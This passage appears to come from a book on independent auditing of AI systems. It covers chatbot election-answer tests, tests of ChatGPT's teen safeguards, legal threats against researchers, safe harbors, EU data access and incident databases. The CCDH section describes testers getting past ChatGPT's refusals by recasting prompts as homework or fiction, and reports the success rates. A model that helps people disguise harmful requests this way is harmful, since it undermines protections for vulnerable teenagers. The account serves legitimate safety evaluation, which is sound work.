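ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find a mistake in it. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year follow-up rule. It had kept some people who were charged again even though it could not have followed them for two years, and had dropped similar people who were not charged again. This raised the overall share of people charged again to 45%, when the correct figure was about 36%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, which involve only people who were not charged again, but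 it makes the positive predictive values in the table too high.

### Voting questions through the API

In autumn 2026 Anthropic objected to a test of its chatbot, Claude, because of how the testers had accessed it. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, had commissioned a study of how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search answered voters' questions before the midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races.

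According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the errors were serious enough that a voter might miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Errors like this are easy to confirm because states publish their deadlines.

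Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because part of the test used its API. This is plausible, because an app may search the web when a bare API request doesn't, and without a search a model may give last year's deadline. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that IFPG said it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

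That is the right check, but "comparable" needs a number. Suppose Claude is wrong 33% of the time through the API and 25% of the time on the website. The testers would need to ask about 500 questions through each route to have a good chance of detecting this difference. With only 50 questions on the website, they could easily find similar rates and miss a real improvement. They should also ask the same questions in the same week, since deadlines and models change.

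The objection also affects only part of the result. If each product gave the same number of answers, excluding Claude would lower the overall error rate from 13.9% to about 11%. Microsoft did not use this defence for Copilot and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The same dispute came up two years earlier over *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), from AI Democracy Projects and Proof News. Election officials and other experts rated AI models' answers to voters' questions, and a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do.

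The testers had used the APIs, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Meta responded that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. This was a fair objection to any headline about what chatbots tell voters. But developers build products for the public on models like Llama 2, and a voting app that used it without further checks could have passed on the answer about the invented text service. The 2024 result is better evidence of what developers had to guard against than of what voters saw. The 2026 testers were in a better position because they already had results from the website when the objection came.

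### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, settings and safeguards that the company turns on for users it knows or suspects are under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when a conversation suggests that the child is in danger. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI employees review every flagged conversation first, and that the company aims to alert parents within an hour.

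Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the product and published its results on 7 October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The report draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Its most widely reported figure comes from one simulated account for a 13-year-old. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from that account. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. The linked parent account received two alerts.

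In a separate test, the group set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and used them to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and none led to an alert.

OpenAI made two objections. The first, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), was that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This mostly doesn't apply to the 450 prompts, which belong to the second round of testing. That round ran from 25 August to 28 September, and alerts about suicide and self-harm had existed since September 2025. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but did not turn them on until 10 September, and the only one in the test arrived a day later. So the launch date could explain why the parent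 heard nothing about eating disorders in the first two weeks, but not why there was only one alert about suicide and self-harm in all five weeks. The delay is also a problem for OpenAI, because a parent who had read the August announcement would have assumed that the new alerts were working.

OpenAI's second objection concerned the new accounts. It told Common Sense Media that two accounts must have been linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. A representative said the company uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, and warned that it might otherwise connect a teenager to "a bad actor". The testers then checked their records and stood by their interpretation. They found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

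The strength of that answer depends on how many of the accounts had been linked for long enough, which they did not say. Suppose alerts worked half the time. If six accounts had been linked for long enough, the chance that none would produce an alert is about 1.6%, so the lack of alerts would be strong evidence of a fault. If only two had been, the chance is 25%, and the lack of alerts would be weak evidence. A better check would be to link a new set of accounts, wait a day and repeat the conversations.

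The testers could hardly have planned for the delay, because OpenAI mentioned it on a help page only after reviewing a draft of their findings. Parents didn't know about it either. A parent who links the accounts because they are already worried about their child may wrongly assume the alerts start immediately.

OpenAI could have made a third objection, about the measure. Two alerts for 251 prompts doesn't mean that the alerts failed more than 99% of the time, because 251 is the wrong denominator. The psychiatrists were deciding which prompts deserved a crisis resource, and it makes sense to give a teenager a hotline number in many situations that don't call for a message to their parents. The prompts also covered more than a dozen conditions, including some that OpenAI had never said would trigger an alert. And one alert may be enough for a whole conversation, even if it contains several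 prompts. A fairer denominator would be the number of separate conversations that met OpenAI's criteria, but counting them would require OpenAI to publish those criteria in more detail.

Common Sense Media's complaint is partly that parents would expect more than this. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI work, said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that parents would take the announcement to mean the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble. It is reasonable to judge the marketing by that expectation, even if it is too demanding a standard for the software.

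The report's claim that some safeguards got worse after the launch is less well supported. Its main mental health test included 201 different prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The share of answers to these that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The testers acknowledge that a change in the underlying model could have caused both shifts, because they ran all of the "before" prompts weeks earlier than the "after" ones. They could separate the effect of the launch from that of a model change by sending the same prompts in the same week from teenage accounts and from adult accounts without the teen settings.

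Alerts did get faster after the launch. The testers received two before it, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure, and two after it, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Four alerts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits OpenAI's commitment.

### CCDH's simulated teenagers

CCDH, which had counted Grok's sexualised images, also ran two tests of how ChatGPT treats 13-year-olds. It published the first in August 2025 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate. By the second, in November 2026, it had become the Center for Countering Digital Harm, according to BetaKit's *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight* (2026), though some news reports still used the old name.

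For the first report, *Fake Friend*, researchers invented three 13-year-olds and gave each 20 set prompts. One asked about suicide and self-harm, one about eating disorders and one about alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that the researchers then repeated each prompt 20 times through the API. They judged 53% of the resulting 1,200 answers harmful.

The 1,200 answers came from only 60 different prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently ChatGPT gives a harmful answer to it, but not how it answers other questions. The margin of error on the 53% is therefore about 13 percentage points, rather than the 3 it would be with 1,200 independent questions, and even 13 assumes that the researchers drew the prompts at random from what teenagers ask. The arithmetic also suggests that all 1,200 answers came through the API, which would not apply protections that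 depend on the age registered to a ChatGPT account.

Press reports made the result sound worse. CCDH found that 47% of the harmful answers included follow-up suggestions, some of which encouraged the user to continue with a harmful topic. Education Week (2025) reported that all of those answers encouraged further harmful behaviour.

FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes a statement in which OpenAI did not dispute the figures. The company said that conversations can begin innocently and "shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was continuing.

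The second report, *Safety Not Found*, addressed one of these weaknesses by using four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 initial prompts got a harmful answer. The researchers then disguised the prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely, for instance as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 82%.

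CCDH wrote on social media that ChatGPT had given harmful advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses", which is easy to misread. The 82% is the share of the 120 prompts that eventually produced a harmful answer, including about 49 that needed no disguise. The researchers disguised the other 71 or so and got harmful answers to roughly 69% of them. These results depend on how many attempts the researchers allowed themselves, so readers need to know that number. If each disguise had only a 20% chance of working, someone who tried five would succeed 67% of the time.

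One objection to both reports is that real teenagers don't behave like this. Google made a similar point about AI Overviews when it said that people had typed nonsensical searches to provoke errors. The objection is weaker here than in Google's case, because pretending that a question is for homework takes no technical skill, and a teenager who wants an answer may well think of it. The 41% figure also doesn't depend on any such pretense. But the researchers chose the 120 prompts themselves, and they were looking for failures.

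Companies can also dispute the definition of "harmful". CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour, even when it came with a warning or a crisis number. In one case ChatGPT said it could not design menus around very low calorie limits but then provided examples, including one for a day with no calories. Few people would call that answer safe. Other cases are probably harder to judge, and CCDH could make its results easier to assess by reporting answers with and without warnings separately.

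Common Sense Media reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same product less than seven weeks earlier, which is a reason to take this seriously. It found that ChatGPT for Teens did not generally provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. In a test on one 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum number of calories and repeatedly told the user to talk to her mother and see a doctor. The product may have changed between the tests, but different prompts and a different definition of harm seem at least as likely to explain why the results differ. The two groups could find out by running each other's prompts and grading transcripts from both tests without knowing which group had produced them.

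CCDH and OpenAI agreed more closely about parental alerts. CCDH linked each of its four accounts to a parent. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent received one, and the other two received none. All three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm. CCDH also noted that its prompts about drugs triggered no alerts. This is a gap in the product, but OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had not said its alerts covered drug use.

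### From failure rates under test to rates among real users

The failure rate in a test is the share of the testers' prompts that produce a failure. The rate among real users also depends on what they ask, how often they ask it and how the system responds to them over time. FOX 29 rightly noted that nobody knew how many real teenagers had received dangerous advice.

The rate of harmful answers in a test can differ greatly from the rate in real use. Suppose that 10 million teenagers use ChatGPT in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 15,000, show signs of suicidal planning, which is the share OpenAI estimated for its users as a whole. If 41% of those 15,000 received a harmful answer, as in CCDH's test, about 6,150 would be affected. If real conversations were much easier for ChatGPT to handle and only 2% received one, 300 would be affected. CCDH's result is compatible with either number, because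 it doesn't show how the test prompts compare with real ones.

The real rate of harm can also be higher than a test suggests. In the second case, suppose that each of the 15,000 teenagers sent ten messages about suicide, and that each message had an independent 2% chance of a harmful answer. A test that sends one message at a time would show a 2% rate, but about 18% of the teenagers, or some 2,700, would receive at least one harmful answer.

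Simulated accounts are a particularly poor guide to safeguards that rely on a user's history. OpenAI says it estimates age partly from how and when someone uses ChatGPT. Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts were about locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teen settings. OpenAI could object that a week of typing by adult testers doesn't resemble a real child's account. But the testers also told ChatGPT they were 13, and it repeated the age back, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the system lacked the information.

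Tests with simulated accounts are still useful. A single well-documented failure can disprove a promise that something will not happen, and repeating the test can show whether the company has fixed the problem. CCDH says that *Fake Friend*, which used such tests, is also helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). But a claim about how many children a product harms needs evidence from real use.

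OpenAI could provide much of that evidence without releasing anyone's conversations. It could randomly sample teenagers' conversations about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, have outside clinicians grade the answers, and publish the failure rate and the definition of failure. For parental alerts, it could publish how many conversations its software flags, how many alerts it sends and how long they take. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked for similar figures when the product launched, including how many people review the flagged chats and how long they spend on each.

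According to Common Sense Media's assessment, published in October 2026, OpenAI had released no safety data on individual features that would let a parent, a school or an independent tester check its claims. Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT that same month. Later editions would be a natural place to publish the missing data.

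## Legal threats, lost access and protection for researchers

OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens after the testers had finished it. A company can also act earlier by forbidding a test, closing the tester's account or threatening to sue, and if that works, nobody has to decide whether the finding is true.

### Five barriers

| Barrier | Who can use it | Effect on an unaffiliated person | Effect on a university researcher |
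|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Any company whose product needs an account | Personal liability, and no lawyer to ask | University lawyers can advise, but may also forbid the project |
| Account ban | The same company, without going to court | Loss of the test and of a personal account | Loss of the test, though colleagues may still have access |
| Higher API price | Whoever controls the data | Payment out of savings | Payment from a grant, if the grant is large enough |
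| Legal letter | Anyone with a lawyer | A legal bill or the end of the project | A reply from the university's lawyers |
| Lawsuit | Anyone who can afford one | Possible ruin, even after a win | The university usually pays, but may drop the research |

Terms of service matter most when a test goes beyond ordinary use. The pharmacist who asks a chatbot 600 questions about medicines is probably breaking no rule, but a tester who registers as a 13-year-old, collects posts automatically or tries to get past a safeguard often breaks one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, write that the leading AI companies' terms prohibit safety research, and so implicitly threaten anyone who does it with a ban or a lawsuit. The companies have a reason for such rules, because a researcher who asks a chatbot for weapon-making instructions looks the same to them as a criminal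 who does.

A company can ban a researcher from its product without hiring a lawyer or giving a reason. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account and reported more. Anyone could see from the images that his finding was correct, but he could no longer test the product.

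The price of data depends on what the tester wants to study. Putting the pharmacist's 600 questions to a model through its API costs a few dollars, but studying what a social network shows its users costs much more. Twitter used to let approved academics collect 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023 it ended free access and began charging $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million. CCDH drew its sample from about 4.6 million of Grok's pictures. Collecting that many posts at the 2023 prices would have taken five months and cost $25,000.

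Companies can also withdraw a tool altogether. Journalists and researchers used Facebook's CrowdTangle to track public posts. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* describes how the company cut back the tool, and in 2024 the company, by then called Meta, shut it down. Only academics and researchers at non-profits can apply to use the replacement, which leaves out most commercial newsrooms and people working alone.

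### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a New York University project, studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing them. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out most of this targeting information, so outsiders could study it only through the volunteers' copies.

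In October 2020 Facebook sent the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a letter telling them to stop and to delete their data. They refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle. The next day The Markup (2021), a news organisation that ran a similar project with its own panel of users, said the volunteers had been providing "an invaluable public service".

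Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy, a serious concern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The data in that scandal had come from a university researcher's app, which collected information about users' friends without their knowledge. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case over its privacy practices and accepted an order to run a strict privacy programme. It cited that order when it disabled the NYU accounts, and said the extension had collected data about people who never installed it.

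Facebook soon acknowledged that the order had not required the bans. On 5 August 2021 Sam Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it had been inaccurate to cite the order as the reason for the bans, and that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's claim about other people's data was also weaker than it first appeared, because those people were mainly advertisers, whose names Facebook already displayed on their ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' posts or information about their friends.

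Neither Facebook's admission nor Levine's letter obliged the company to restore access, because a company can keep a ban even after its stated reason is shown to be wrong.

### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch launched a study of Instagram, which Facebook also owned, on 3 March 2020, using a similar method. More than 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their feeds to a database, so the group could compare what Instagram showed them with what the accounts they followed had posted. PetaPixel's *Facebook Shut Down Research Firm Investigating Instagram’s Algorithm* (2021) lists newsrooms in France, the Netherlands and Germany as partners. The group concluded that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin, and later that it favoured right-wing content.

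Facebook called AlgorithmWatch to a meeting in May 2021. According to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*, AlgorithmWatch says that Facebook accused it of breaching Instagram's terms of service and spoke of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project on 13 July. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had made no such threat and had repeatedly tried to find a way for the study to continue without violating users' privacy.

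Both accounts could be honest, since a company lawyer may regard that phrase as routine while a small non-profit takes it as a threat to sue. The privacy concern also had some substance. A volunteer can agree to share their own feed, but the feed contains posts by other people who have not agreed to this. No regulator or court ever considered whether the group's handling of those posts met European privacy law.

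The NYU researchers, who had lawyers, continued for almost ten months after an explicit written demand, while AlgorithmWatch closed its study about two months after a meeting. Two cases can't show that the university made the difference, but this contrast is what one would expect if the fear of legal costs mattered more than the strength of the legal claim. Facebook also sent such demands to individuals. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook goes after the creator of InstaPy* reports on a November 2021 letter to a lone programmer whose free software automated Instagram likes. That software was not research, and Facebook had better grounds for objecting to it, but an unaffiliated auditor would receive the same kind of letter.

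### X's lawsuit against CCDH

In February 2023 CCDH's report *Toxic Twitter* estimated that ten accounts Twitter had banned and then reinstated would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. Twitter, by then renamed X, sued CCDH on 31 July 2023 for at least tens of millions of dollars. It claimed that CCDH had cherry-picked data to frighten advertisers away.

Judge Charles Breyer's order in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024) describes two ways CCDH allegedly obtained data. For *Toxic Twitter*, it used a program that ran Twitter's search function and collected 9,615 public posts by the ten accounts. Twitter's terms prohibited this kind of automatic copying, called *scraping*, without the company's consent. For other publications, CCDH allegedly used a login belonging to another non-profit, the European Climate Foundation, to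 search Twitter data held by the analytics company Brandwatch. X claimed that the scraping broke its contract with CCDH. It also claimed that using the borrowed login violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole suit on 25 March 2024. The contract claim failed over damages. X's losses had come from advertisers who stopped buying after they read CCDH's work, and X conceded at the hearing that it had alleged no loss that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the posts without telling anyone. Under California law, a company can recover only losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the parties made their contract, and CCDH had joined Twitter in 2019, three years before Elon Musk bought it and let banned users return.

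Breyer's second reason was based on freedom of speech. A company that wants compensation for damage to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation, and a company as prominent as X would have to show that the critic published something false, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. X had not tried to show this, and Breyer concluded that it wanted the damages without having to prove the falsehood.

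X also argued that it needed to protect its users' data. Breyer replied that security and safety "have nothing to do with this case", because CCDH had copied only public posts. He accepted that mass scraping can overload a website, but found it implausible that scraping 9,615 posts had done so. The CFAA claim failed because that law covers only technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X had alleged none. Breyer used California's law against *SLAPPs* (strategic lawsuits against public participation) to strike out X's three state-law claims. That law lets judges end such cases early and makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

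The decision protects other researchers less than its language suggests. Breyer did not rule on whether CCDH had broken the scraping ban, whether such a ban is enforceable against researchers, or whether using another organisation's login counts as unauthorised access. A company with evidence of overloaded servers could get further than X did. Breyer also did not need to decide whether CCDH's $19 million estimate was sound, so the case is not evidence for or against the report.

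X appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed with the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, urges the appeal court to go further and declare scraping bans void when companies use them against public-interest journalism and research. The judges seemed sceptical of X's case at the hearing, which apparently took place in autumn 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court seems not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

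### The cost of winning

Even a defendant who wins every ruling can lose a lot of time and money. X sued another watchdog, Media Matters, in November 2023 over a report that major brands' advertisements were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. By July 2025, Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees, according to The New York Times. X's suits account for only part of that bill, because Media Matters was also fighting other cases, including investigations by state officials. A company can also sue abroad. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that a US appeal court lifted an order blocking X's defamation case in Ireland because Media Matters had waited too long to object.

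Universities have more money, but they can decide that the research isn't worth the trouble. Private plaintiffs, with help from the campaign group America First Legal, sued researchers from the Election Integrity Partnership, which had tracked online election rumours and included a team at Stanford. DiResta (2026), one of the defendants, reports in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that a judge dismissed the case after three years and that an appeal court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. By then Stanford had wound down most of the team's work, after spending millions of dollars on lawyers for this and related cases.

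Even a small chance of a lawsuit can deter an unaffiliated person from publishing an audit. Suppose they see a 1 in 200 chance of being sued and expect the defence to cost $200,000. The expected cost is $1,000, perhaps more than the cost of the audit itself, and the worst case is bankruptcy. A university can spread that risk over hundreds of projects. Anti-SLAPP laws help because a lawyer may take on a strong defence in the hope of recovering fees, but not every US state has such a law.

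### Safe harbors and good-faith research

Software companies faced a similar problem with people who look for security flaws, and many now promise not to sue those who follow certain rules. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to make a similar promise for safety testing. The academic paper behind the letter proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also not close their accounts, or at least give them an independent appeal if it did.

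Banning researchers costs a company much less than suing them, so the technical safe harbor would probably matter more in practice. It is also harder to design, because the company has to distinguish testers from attackers during the test. The paper suggests letting outside bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance. That could work well for academics, but someone like Southen would again need an institution to vouch for him, as newcomers to arXiv need an endorser.

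Publishing a method for getting round a safeguard can help people who would never have found it, at least until the company fixes the flaw. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that safety testing brings no additional risk because hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. A better defence of the safe harbor is that it protects only people who follow strict rules, which can include a delay before publication. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies support the idea, but that several said they would change nothing until a government made them.

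Researchers in the United States have some protection from federal prosecution. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms, for instance by creating fictional accounts on a housing site, is not enough on its own for a federal charge. A federal court had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to use false profiles to test for discrimination. A tester who poses as a 13-year-old therefore has little reason to fear federal prosecution.

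But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. The policy also covers only security research, which may not include testing for biased or dangerous answers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

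HackerOne published its own safe harbor for AI research in 2026 to fill this gap. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the pharmacist tested a pharmacy chain's chatbot built on another company's model, the model's developer could still close the pharmacist's account.

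It is unclear which companies have adopted the framework. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, but CyberScoop and Help Net Security named none in their coverage of the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply to CyberScoop's questions before publication. Anthropic's own disclosure policy protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and who notify the company before they publish. These terms suit security researchers better than journalists, whose purpose is to inform readers.

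### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

A safe harbor lets researchers use whatever access they already have. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires companies to provide data. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

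The first is for *vetted researchers*, who can request internal data, such as records of how a recommendation system ranks posts. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern *systemic risks* in the EU, a category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the company a binding request. The detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. A non-profit can qualify if research is its main purpose, but newspapers generally can't, nor can someone working alone.

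The second route, in Article 40(12), covers data that is already public on the platform. Unlike the first, it does not require applicants to belong to a research organisation, and it expressly includes researchers at non-profits. Raji and colleagues read the Act as limiting access to academics, but they were writing before it became law. CCDH or AI Forensics could use this route to collect Grok's public posts. A freelance journalist or an independent programmer also has an arguable claim, since the article requires applicants to be independent of commercial interests, but not to have an employer. However, applicants must first persuade the platform, which may read "researcher" more narrowly.

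Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Act. For one of the three breaches, the Commission found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The Commission has therefore ruled against the kind of ban that Breyer did not rule on in California. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In October 2025, the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to obtain.

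Researchers can go to court themselves, but delay is a problem there too. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data about the coming German election. The court withdrew the order in May, after the election, because the group had waited too long for its request to count as urgent.

Article 40 also leaves out most AI systems. A hospital's risk score is not an online platform, and a chatbot comes under the Digital Services Act only if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, or if the Commission designates the chatbot itself. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the EU's AI Act, which does cover high-risk systems like the hospital's, gives outside researchers no right to data or models. They want access under both laws to include non-profits and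 investigative journalists.

### How much research the threats have stopped

The best-documented cases are those where a company visibly acted. Facebook disabled the NYU accounts, Midjourney banned Southen, and X sued CCDH and Media Matters. The closure of the Instagram study is slightly weaker evidence, because the two sides disagree about whether Facebook threatened anyone. These cases prove that companies sometimes use their power against critics, but they are too few to show how often. Most also involve social networks, so they provide little evidence about how AI developers treat people who test chatbots.

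A 2023 survey cited in Breyer's order suggests a much larger effect. In it, 167 academics and researchers reported that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or diverted, and more than half of those asked feared that X would sue them. Reuters, which reported the survey, counted 30 studies cancelled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to other platforms. The 27 were not lost to research, and some of the stalled studies may have resumed. Twitter had also recently ended free access to its data, which would have halted many projects even without the fear of a lawsuit. People whose work had suffered also had more reason to respond to the survey.

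The claim that legal risk deters AI testing rests mostly on inference. Klyman and colleagues argue that thousands of researchers without connections at AI companies "may be unwilling" to risk breaking the terms of service. That is plausible, but they don't count abandoned tests. The small number of lawsuits over chatbot tests doesn't refute their argument, because researchers who are deterred don't run the tests they could be sued over.

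Some groups continue testing despite legal threats. CCDH counted Grok's images on X while X's appeal against it was still pending, and it tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to invented children. But CCDH has lawyers, donors and a public profile, so a lone tester might not do the same. A survey could ask independent testers which projects they had dropped and why, with separate answers for cost, lost access and legal fear. People who gave up before publishing anything would be hard to find, since they aren't on any list.

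## Incident databases, regulators and courts

A finding that withstands objections from the company and its lawyers can still be forgotten once news coverage ends. It lasts longer if it is recorded in an incident database, a regulator's file or a court record. Incident databases require the least evidence and courts the most, but a court case can take years and may end without a ruling on whether the finding is true.

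### Three incident databases

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection much like the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor covers similar material but relies more on software.

| Database | Who submits | Evidence needed | Who edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, even anonymously | A link to a published account | Human editors |
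| AIAAIC | Anyone who gives a name | Published sources, mostly news | A small team |
| OECD monitor | Mainly software that collects news | News articles | Mainly software |

Editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They don't repeat the test or interview the person harmed. The database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm, so an entry is evidence that someone publicly made a claim, not that the claim is true. An entry is still useful because it keeps sources, such as NEDA's statement about Tessa, in one place.

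Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that entries in incident databases are typically news events. One entry describes how police in New Orleans used face recognition software despite a ban, but includes little about how often the software fails.

The databases therefore reflect which harms newsrooms choose to cover. Suppose that in one year chatbot advice injures 100 people and a faulty formula cuts 100 people's care. If reporters write about 30 of the injuries and publish one story about the formula, the database will have 30 entries for chatbots and one for the formula. Someone who counts entries will think chatbots did 30 times as much damage. Researchers can make the same mistake, because many look for cases in these databases, as Johnson and colleagues did for their 40 campaigns.

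### Pooling individual reports

*Aggregated individual reporting* would collect evidence from the people affected, without waiting for a news story. Anyone who had a bad experience with a particular AI system would report it to an administrator, who would pool the reports and act if a pattern appeared. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Dai, Raji and their co-authors know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, though vaccine regulators have run a similar one for decades.

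Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how such reports could reveal that a system harms one group more than others. The administrator needs to know each group's share of the people subject to the system, and compares it with the group's share of the reports. The calculation is:

true relative risk ≥ β/b

Here β is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. The group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as the average. The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate.

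Suppose women over 55 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 17.5% of the people who report an unfair refusal. The ratio of these shares, β, is 1.75. If these women file at most 25% more reports per unfair refusal than other applicants, b is 1.25, and their true rate of unfair refusals is at least β/b = 1.4 times the average. No single applicant could have known this, because each saw only one refusal.

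The number of reports matters too. With 40 reports, 17.5% is seven people, and chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in ten. The same share of 400 reports is 70 people, which would almost never happen by chance. But an administrator who checks dozens of groups after every new report has many opportunities to mistake a chance result for a real pattern.

One test that Dai and colleagues propose deals with this by imagining a gambler for each group. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were equal to the chosen threshold. If the true share is no higher than the threshold, the chance of the gambler ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often the administrator looks.

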